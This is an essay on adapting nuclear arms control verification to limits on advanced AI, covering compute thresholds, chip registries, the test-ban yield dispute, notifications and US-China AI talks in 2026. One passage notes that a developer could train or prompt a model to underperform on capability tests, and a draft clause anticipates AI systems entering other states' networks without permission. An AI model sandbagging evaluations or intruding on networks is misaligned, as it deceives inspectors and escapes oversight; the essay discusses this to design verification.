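# Can Nuclear Arms Control Verification Be Adapted to Advanced AI, and Would It Bind the Major Powers?

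## Nuclear verification and the AI limits it might serve

Nuclear arms control verification checks whether states keep their agreements on nuclear weapons and nuclear material. For more than fifty years, governments have done this using satellites, radar, seismic sensors, written declarations, and inspectors with tape measures and radiation detectors. They use the evidence to judge whether the other side has complied. Responding to a breach is enforcement, a separate and often harder problem.

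People who want international limits on advanced AI often return to this history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from it. Arms control offers few other precedents for verification. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counted over a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in the rest of arms control since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

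### Safeguards and arms control

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay he co-wrote with James McKeon, separates two nuclear traditions that AI proposals often mix.

One kind of nuclear verification is safeguards, the accounting and inspection of civilian nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nuclear power and nuclear weapons use overlapping equipment. For example, an operator can rearrange the centrifuges that enrich uranium for fuel so that they enrich it for a bomb. So a state declares its uranium, plutonium and facilities, and IAEA inspectors check that nothing has gone missing. Panda and McKeon call this intra-state verification, which concerns what a country does with its own civilian programme. It aims to detect promptly the diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon.

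The other tradition is arms control verification, in which rival states check each other's weapons. It has no standard form, because the parties negotiate a protocol for each agreement. They may want to confirm that the other side has stayed under a numerical limit or has not tested a weapon, or they may want to see more of what it is doing. Methods range from stationing foreign monitors at a missile plant to relying only on remote sensing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but it already has a worldwide network of some 300 stations that detect the sound and airborne traces of explosions. States also watch each other with their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which the field calls national technical means.

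The difference matters for AI because it determines who must accept inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. An AI agreement that copied this rule would inspect everyone except the leaders, whose restraint it would need. AI shares features with both traditions, so neither fits it fully. The chips sit in commercial data centres and have many harmless uses, much like civilian nuclear material. But the states that own most of them are major powers (states strong enough to resist outside punishment, above all the United States, China and Russia), and they regard each other as the Soviet Union and the United States did.

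Most of the precedents come from a handful of treaties:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), open for signature since 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members never to acquire the bomb.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles; the two states signed it in 1987 and, as Global Security Review notes, the United States withdrew in 2019.
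- START I, which the same two states signed in 1991 and which ran until 2009, reduced their long-range nuclear forces.
- New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).
- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a multilateral ban on chemical weapons, useful for comparison because it lets one party demand an inspection of another that it suspects.

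Each agreement needs an accountable item, the thing that inspectors count. This is nuclear material under the NPT, and it was missiles, bombers and warheads under the START treaties.

Baker looked at non-proliferation, American-Russian arms limits and test bans, and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system that states had widely put into practice for each. Those systems faced a few known attempts at serious violation and detected all of them, though the record would not include violations that nobody noticed. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Under the older IAEA system, inspectors concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones.

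*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how demanding such systems are by scoring 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. START I scored highest (58.69), followed by New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74), all of which were between two superpowers. Miars, Riley and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and the score measures what the parties agreed to on paper, not how often they detected violations.

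### What an AI agreement could limit or reveal

If the United States and China wanted something comparable for AI, they could count the specialised chips that run large models or register the data centres that house them. They could require a developer to declare a large training run, or to get an independent auditor's approval before starting one. They could also base the rule on a model's capabilities. One of Baker's examples is that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain level on an objective benchmark. A milder agreement would only require the parties to disclose things such as test results or serious accidents.

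A training run is the process that produces a model. The developer passes huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. All of this is arithmetic, and the unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations in the run. (Writers also use FLOPS or FLOP/s for operations per second, which is the speed of a chip and a frequent source of confusion.)

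The total follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × running time in seconds

A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) if it achieved 40% of its top speed. With a tenth of the chips, the same run would take nearly three years. An inspector who establishes the number and type of chips and the time available can therefore calculate a ceiling on the training compute without examining the model.

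That is most of the reason proposals tend to start with chips and training compute. The rest is that chips look like the nearest equivalent to nuclear material. Baker explains that safeguards concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while design and assembly are comparatively simple. Unlike data and algorithms, chips are solid objects that large-scale training needs by the thousand, and their supply chain, as Sastry and colleagues argued in a 2024 work that Hatz reviews, is concentrated enough to give governments some leverage.

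Sastry and colleagues also recognized limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips emit no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to find. Once somebody releases a model's weights, other people can copy them, a form of proliferation that has no direct nuclear parallel and that even a perfect inventory of chips would not stop. The calculation above also gives only the maximum amount of computation possible, not its purpose, since the same cluster could have spent those hundred days answering customers' questions.

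Baker considered only training on industrial-scale quantities of specialised chips, checked through mechanisms on the chips themselves. He judged that the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to levels that states had managed in the nuclear case, provided two preparations were made. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways of checking hardware without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up an incomplete system early, with powers they could expand quickly if the political will appeared. Miars and colleagues are more cautious. They think reporting duties and trigger-based compliance could carry over to the most advanced models, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to arrange or justify. Their judgment comes from a two-day research sprint, and nobody has tested it on a real data centre.

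Diplomacy has not come near any of this, and the US-Chinese aims and agreement described below include nothing that an inspector could count. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on advanced AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and open a channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent added that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*).

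### The decline of verified agreements

Nuclear verification has itself weakened. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two largest arsenals without formal monitoring for the first time in decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* considers an equally robust replacement unlikely in the near term, partly because Russia opposes intrusive inspections. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen, but the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) calls the language of that promise modest and non-committal.

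Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, show that the trouble goes back further. They worked at the same sprint as Miars and colleagues, which Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament held in April 2026, and they sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

| Level | What it involves |
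|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and can confirm what states report |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody checks |
| Consultation | Parties can raise concerns, with no binding mechanism |
| None | No oversight at all |

The bottom level has the most agreements, nearly 40% of the total. At the top level, states concluded 17 new agreements in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

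Tefera and colleagues define the top category by an independent body with access rights, but their examples include the INF Treaty, under which the two superpowers inspected each other, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. According to Baker, the first agreement from those talks relied on satellites and presumably spies, with no inspectors. A stricter reading of the definition could lower the totals for the earlier decades but could not add any agreements to the 2000s, so the drop to zero stands. Tefera and colleagues attribute the drop to politics. They argue that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that this opportunity ended as the optimism of the post-Soviet years collapsed.

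It is hard to tell from averages over 128 agreements which parts of a nuclear treaty would be worth copying. In *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, another analysis from the sprint, Schwab studied one such part, the triggers. A trigger for an inspection, for example, is an event or finding that prompts one outside the routine. She asked whether nuclear agreements follow a design template of their own and, if so, whether it can transfer to AI. To find out, she compared nuclear agreements with chemical and biological ones, keeping only those from 1963 onwards that at least one of the United States, Russia and China had signed. The comparison is sensible because if triggers look much the same across very different weapons, their design probably does not depend on anything specific to nuclear weapons, which strengthens the case for trying it on AI. However, her premise that AI development is state-centric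 is open to doubt, since private companies build most of the leading American models.

### The dispute over the analogy

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and OpenAI head Sam Altman has suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Both ideas come from civilian nuclear governance. The commission regulates American power plants and does not check a rival's weapons.

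The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues that nuclear agreements became possible largely because engineers built the means to verify them, and that AI now needs the same. Panda and McKeon, who come from the nuclear field, accept that technology limited what verification could do, but they think the main obstacles were always political. Recent events support their view. The treaty limiting Russian and American missiles lapsed in February 2026 even though the methods for counting them still existed.

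Critics of the analogy tend to start with how broadly AI can be used. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls nuclear-based policy conceptually flawed, above all because AI is a general-purpose technology. An essay in War on the Rocks notes that governments keep nuclear weapons under guard, while AI companies make money by spreading their product as widely and quickly as they can. Other critics whom Hatz reviews add that software is hard to detect, that the field moves very fast, and that states have never agreed on how dangerous AI is.

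Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without being close, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, warns of what is likely to fail, and makes bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, also finds partial value in the comparison, in the form of shared norms and reciprocal steps to reduce risk. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they give less support to using a treaty's inspection procedure in a data centre, where each difference between the two technologies has to be considered separately. The breadth of AI is a serious objection to any general ban but a much weaker one to a rule on very large training runs. The intangibility of software is a bigger problem for rules about capabilities than for rules about chips. Private ownership is less new than it sounds, since safeguards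 already depend on the operators of nuclear facilities, who must keep accounts and report them to their governments.

*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that the harder and more urgent task is to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks. A government that does not know how many chips its own companies are running cannot make reliable declarations to anyone else.

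## Choosing what to count and where to set the threshold

Governments that want to exchange declarations first have to agree on what to declare. American and Soviet negotiators worried most about warheads, but a warhead is small enough to store in a bunker, where satellites can't detect it. So they counted launchers: missile silos, submarine tubes and bombers. Satellites can detect silos, and a warhead with nothing to carry it is much less of a threat.

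This left gaps, which the parties handled with counting rules. New START, for instance, counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many it actually carried, and ignored warheads in storage. Its limit of 1,550 warheads therefore did not cover either side's full arsenal, but each side could check the other's count.

Launchers were once harder to count. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch pads for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans wanted inspectors at both missile and space sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the militaries had moved their missiles into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open pads. American analysts could now tell the two apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.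 The two governments then agreed their first limits on launchers.

The IAEA had to decide how large a discrepancy matters as well as what to count, because a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium cannot account for every gram. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The figure helps the agency decide how carefully and how often to measure.

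Exports can also be counted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to sell certain nuclear materials and equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards will cover the nuclear material involved. The Zangger Committee, a group of supplier states, turned this rule into a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers the demand for safeguards. (This is unrelated to the inspection triggers that Schwab studied.) The advantage is that accounting starts with the sale, before anyone has to look for the equipment. But lists can become outdated. The Zangger Committee updated its list regularly, while the one kept by a second group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, fell behind new technology.

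Chips would suit this approach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chips, identity checks on buyers and checks on the chips' location after sale. An exporting government could license large shipments only to buyers that join such a registry.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

Verifiers can count missile silos, but they have to estimate the size of an underground explosion. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows how much trouble that can cause. Its threshold was a limit of 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, on any underground weapon test by the United States or the Soviet Union.

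The treaty's 150-kiloton limit had little to do with verification. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, but President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow in 1974. Overnight, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the Pentagon insisted on at least 150, so he raised the offer before the Soviets could reply. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits. The treaty also gave both sides almost two years before it took effect, and the United States used the time to test new warheads well above the limit.

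To estimate a yield, seismologists averaged the size of the shock waves at many stations and converted the result with a formula:

seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

The United States had derived A and B from its own tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. Without the correction, the formula overestimates the size of Soviet tests. American seismologists had known about the problem since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

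Officials put the overall uncertainty at a factor of 2, meaning that if a test was really 150 kilotons, 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300. Part of this was random error, which seismologists could reduce by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. Three independent methods, each with a random error of a factor of 2, give a combined error of 2<sup>1/√3</sup>, or about 1.5. Averaging doesn't fix an error in the correction for the test site's geology. To fix that, seismologists need to measure an explosion of known size at the site.

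From 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well over the limit. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed unanimously that the figures needed a site correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, tests near the limit could look like breaches. For most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

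In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for geology. The *Science* article *Test ban compliance* held that remote seismology was not accurate enough to verify the treaty. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since a measurement can be too poor both to prove compliance and to support an accusation.

The yield estimates did not support the accusation. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and the same methods put roughly as many American tests above that limit. A state that always tested at exactly 150 kilotons should expect about half its tests to be estimated higher. The uncertainty also gave little cover for cheating. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at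 150 or below. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered the same factor-of-2 uncertainty good enough because they expected to notice a sustained programme of oversized tests and saw little military value in a single one.

The treaty's design made the problem worse. Its protocol required the parties to exchange data, including the yields of two tests at each geologically distinct site, which would have helped calibrate the formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and some senators were unwilling to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough.

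The Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988 broke the deadlock by having each side set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site and let the other measure it. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test, very close to the on-site measurements. They took this as support for earlier findings that the Soviet Union had kept to the treaty.

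The American test was more embarrassing because CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. The Soviet news agency said that distant seismic stations had measured 140, the planned yield. The test was probably below the limit, as Washington insisted.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the treaty's ratification in December 1990 to the experiments' success. Van der Vink and Paine, critics of the Reagan and Bush administrations, see the measurement dispute largely as a pretext for officials who did not want further limits on testing. The experiments could not change that motive, but they gave both sides shared data and some experience with each other's instruments.

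An AI agreement would face a problem similar to the site correction. An inspector can count chips and look up their top speed, but the share of that speed a developer achieves varies with the software and the network. The parties could calibrate their estimates by watching each other do a training run of known size. They would also need to agree in advance how far over the threshold a reading must be to count as a breach. The test ban's "whoops" clause allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

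### Telling military from civilian use

Measurement error is one difficulty. Another is that most things worth limiting also have peaceful uses. An article in War on the Rocks draws on a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who use two variables to explain when this prevents agreement.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, whether the two uses share a production process, how the owner deploys it, and how quickly one use can turn into the other. Verification needs more intelligence or closer inspection when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If a technology is highly integrated, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others, and governments weigh that exposure heavily.

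Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 kinds of armament technology, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of plutonium and enriched uranium: agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern space systems: almost no agreements |

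Anti-satellite weapons are an example of the bottom right-hand corner. When the two superpowers discussed a ban in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian but could not work out how to prove it, and they had similar suspicions about Soviet satellites. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that a comprehensive ban was unverifiable and that the inspections needed to help verify it would reveal too much.

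Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category. They doubt that states can limit military AI at all and suggest rules on behaviour instead, even though such rules allow a response only after the damage is done.

This warning is serious, but it applies less directly to chips and training runs than to military AI systems. The classification covers weapons and the platforms that carry them but leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it has not been tested on chips, the item most AI proposals start by counting. A rule on all large training runs would also avoid the need to separate military from civilian ones. The superpowers did something similar in 1976, when they applied the 150-kiloton limit to individual explosions for digging and mining so that neither could pass off an oversized weapon test as engineering. They also capped the combined yield of a group of simultaneous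 explosions. An AI agreement would need a similar combined limit for a developer that splits one training run across several data centres.

Integration is harder to get around. The same large cluster may serve both a chatbot and an intelligence agency, and an inspector checking its chips may learn about both. War on the Rocks places AI computing somewhere between a missile silo, which is large, fixed and easy to identify, and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

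### Four things an AI agreement could count

| Accountable item | Can outsiders observe it? | Does it track danger? | Does civilian use look the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes at the factory or on a declared site; hard to find once hidden | Loosely: they cap how much computation is possible | Yes |
| Data-centre capacity | Large sites show up through their buildings, power and cooling | Loosely, but it covers running models as well as training them | Yes |
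| Training compute | Only with the operator's records or chips that log their own work | Better, though the relationship changes over time | Yes, unless someone examines the work itself |
| Tested capability | Only with access to the model | Most directly, for dangers that somebody has thought to test | Often: finding a software flaw helps defenders and attackers |

The candidates differ little in the last column. The choice is mostly a trade-off between how easy something is to see and how much it matters, because one rises down the table as the other falls.

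Tested capability is the most direct measure of what people are worried about. Al Ramiah and colleagues still reject it as the main test for halting a training run, arguing that evaluations cannot find a danger nobody has anticipated. They also want to intervene before a dangerous capability appears, and a finished model may already have one. Between rivals, a developer who wants a low score can also train or prompt a model to perform badly, so the inspecting side would need enough access to rule that out.

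Theoretical speed is an imperfect measure of a data centre's capacity. Two centres with the same speed can differ a good deal in what they can train, because their chips may spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep measures of memory and network speed for secondary checks, since these are too complex and variable to set a clear threshold. They choose training compute as the main measure, with cluster speed as a companion.

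### The thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly made the same choice. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, at which point the developer must notify the European Commission. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. President Biden's 2023 executive order also set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, with a separate threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These thresholds trigger legal duties but do not limit how large a training run may be.

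These figures can be converted into chips and days of training. Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second in training, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a day. At that rate, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips or most of a year on 10,000. The European threshold is a tenth as high, so 10,000 chips would reach it in 29 days. Newer chips are faster, so the number needed is falling.

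The two figures in Biden's order describe much the same facility. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so a cluster that reaches 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second has about 100,000 of them and could cross the training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month. Because a building of that size is hard to hide, a verifier checking compliance with a 10<sup>26</sup> limit could start with a fairly short list of sites, although a developer could still exceed the limit by running a smaller cluster for longer.

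### A number that will not stay put

Unfortunately, the amount of compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers improve their algorithms. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, a limit meant to hold capability constant has to fall as well:

limit after t years = original limit ÷ g<sup>t</sup>

If the improvement is threefold each year, the limit must fall ninefold in two years, from 10<sup>26</sup> to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If it is sixfold, the limit must fall 36-fold, to about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Negotiators who disagreed about the rate would be a factor of 4 apart after two years, a larger gap than the factor of 2 that the superpowers argued over for much of the 1980s.

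Efficiency gains also reduce the number of chips needed. A training run that once needed 100,000 H100s for 29 days would need about 11,000 after two years of threefold annual gains, and about 400 after five. Satellites are good at finding a site with 100,000 H100s, but they can't help find 400, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

Plutonium has nothing comparable. Better design does reduce the amount a bomb needs, from about 6 kg at Nagasaki to the 4 kg that the US government has acknowledged can be enough. Critics have long argued that the significant quantity is too high, but physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, so the dispute covers a small range. When the IAEA (2022) revised its safeguards glossary after two decades, it kept the figure for plutonium at 8 kg.

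Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should regularly revise the compute threshold, guided by a broad set of capability tests. The panel would lower the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than its predecessors needed. They would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are still imprecise. They cite the EU as an example of quick revision, since the Commission can change the figure without a full vote of Parliament.

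This works less well between rivals. The United States and China have no shared equivalent of the Commission, and each would suspect the other of proposing whichever number suited its own developers. They could agree to lower the limit automatically each year unless both sides decided otherwise. Even then, the leading companies hold the best evidence about efficiency, and they treat their algorithms as trade secrets. A company whose methods were twice as efficient as its rivals' would get twice as much out of the same limit, and would have a strong incentive to hide it.

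How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the purpose is to limit capability, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. War on the Rocks considers a milder bargain, in which the two countries declare their largest training runs to avoid surprising each other. A threshold for that purpose has to catch the largest current runs, so it could stay the same or even rise if those runs keep growing. It would miss small runs that produce dangerous models, but it would remain checkable for longer.

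### Compute outside the main training run

Training compute has also become a less complete measure, because developers now get much of their improvement elsewhere.

One source is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a large number of problems after the main training run, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which from outside looks like a model answering customers. The developer can also spread this work over several sites more easily than the main run. California's law requires developers to include reinforcement learning in their total. That is the right rule, but an inspector from a rival state would have to find this computation before counting it.

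Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of active parameters (weights the model uses at a given step) times the number of tokens (fragments of text). The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which puts the main training run at about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which it released in January 2025. In the company's own tests, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming benchmarks.

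The other source is inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. An operator can let the model reason for longer, or have it produce a thousand answers and keep the best. Neither adds to training compute. A model that stayed under a training limit can therefore become more capable after inspectors have approved it, if its owner runs it on more chips.

A limit on total capacity would cover this, since the same chips train models and answer queries. It would also restrict every business that sells AI services, which makes it a much larger demand on a government. Declaring capacity is a smaller demand, and each side would know how much the other could train or run even while they were still arguing about where to set a limit on training.

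## Declarations and advance notifications

Under START I and New START, verification began with an exchange of baseline declarations, in which each side listed its missiles, launchers and bombers base by base and gave technical details of each type. Both sides updated the figures every six months. Between updates, the owner sent a notification, a short message in an agreed format, whenever one of these items moved, changed status or took part in a test.

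START I's notification protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, had separate sections on movements, conversions and eliminations, flight tests, new types of weapon and arrangements for inspections. One section covered dispersals, when a country sends mobile missiles out of their bases, which may look like preparation for war. Another dealt with requests for a country to make its weapons easier to observe by satellite, for example by parking mobile launchers in the open. An annex set out which details the parties could make public.

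New START kept the same sequence. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. Each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory and report most other changes within five days. Over the treaty's first twelve years, the two sides exchanged about 25,000 notifications, or nearly six a day.

A notification is only the sender's claim, so its value depends on what the receiver can check it against. Suppose Russia reports that a missile has moved from a base to a repair plant. American satellites may photograph either place that week. The next inspectors at the base will expect one fewer missile, and they can read the identifiers on those that remain. The notification also has to agree with every earlier and later notification about the same missile.

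This makes a long deception risky even when each lie is fairly safe. If a false message has a 5% chance of conflicting with something the receiver observes, and hiding a group of missiles takes 50 such messages, the probability of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. (That assumes the chances are independent. A careful cheat could improve the odds by moving missiles between satellite passes, but would have to keep it up for years.)

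A country that fails to give a required notification also risks being caught. The duty to notify makes the sighting of a missile on a railway wagon evidence of a breach if an analyst finds no matching message, even if the country's total is still under the limit. Without that duty, the sighting alone would not show that anything was wrong.

### Messages that prevent a misreading

Washington and Moscow also sent each other notices to keep either side from mistaking an accident or a test for an attack, not to verify anything.

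The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In a 1971 agreement on accidents, they promised to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices with a direct link. A 1988 agreement then required at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

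War on the Rocks classes such arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary and often lack the verification that arms control agreements have. They rely instead on a government's own incentive to be honest. A government about to test a missile wants its rival to believe the notice, because the rival might otherwise retaliate, but it has much less reason to be honest about a missile it is hiding.

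The risk reduction centres used the same equipment for crisis messages and treaty notifications, so the people who would have handled a crisis message spent their days exchanging routine ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) makes a similar point about the Cold War as a whole, when arms control was often one of the few channels between the superpowers. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' role to cyber crises.

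Crisis arrangements can outlast a treaty, but not reliably. When Russia stopped sending New START notifications in 2023, it said it would continue the launch notices under the 1988 agreement. According to War on the Rocks, it also stopped sharing information about its armed forces that year under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building arrangement.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

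The United States and China have less practice, and their record is discouraging. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer their American counterparts' calls. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explained that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days or longer.

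A better example came in September 2024, when China gave the United States some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. But China had planned that launch, so its leaders could approve the message beforehand. The balloon required an answer within hours, and a runaway AI system would too.

The two governments are now building a channel for that case. On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed incident alerts to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip export controls were not discussed. Within a week the governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side. The two match closely, except that the Americans call the subject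 "super intelligence". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

China's commerce ministry describes the September talks as the first round of the dialogue and as part of US-China trade consultations, according to its statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Being part of the trade consultations gives the dialogue an existing structure for meetings but also exposes it to trade disputes. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

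The next exchange was due in November. A day after that rule, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what a government should do when it receives an alert. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th. The outcome of the exchange is still unclear.

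The results officials announced that month came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November and had little substance. Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no details of what these would be or when they would be negotiated. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions.

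Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two capitals need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. The Cold War centres developed that habit by exchanging treaty messages. A line used only for serious AI incidents might sit idle for months, and its first message would reach people who had never handled one. Routine notices about chips and data centres would give staff regular practice.

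### Drafting the AI version

An AI agreement modelled on START would need at least four duties. The numbers in this draft are only illustrative:

1. Inventory: each party lists its large data centres, with their location, power capacity, operator, main tenants, and the type and serial number of every advanced chip. It updates the list every six months.
2. Transfers: the sender gives notice before shipping more than 1,000 advanced chips, and the receiver confirms their arrival within five days.
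3. Training runs: a party gives 30 days' notice of any run that it expects to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with the site, the chips, the dates and the expected training compute. It reports the actual figure at the end.
4. Incidents: within 24 hours of learning that an AI system under its jurisdiction has entered another party's networks without permission, a party reports which networks, what the system did and whether it is still running.

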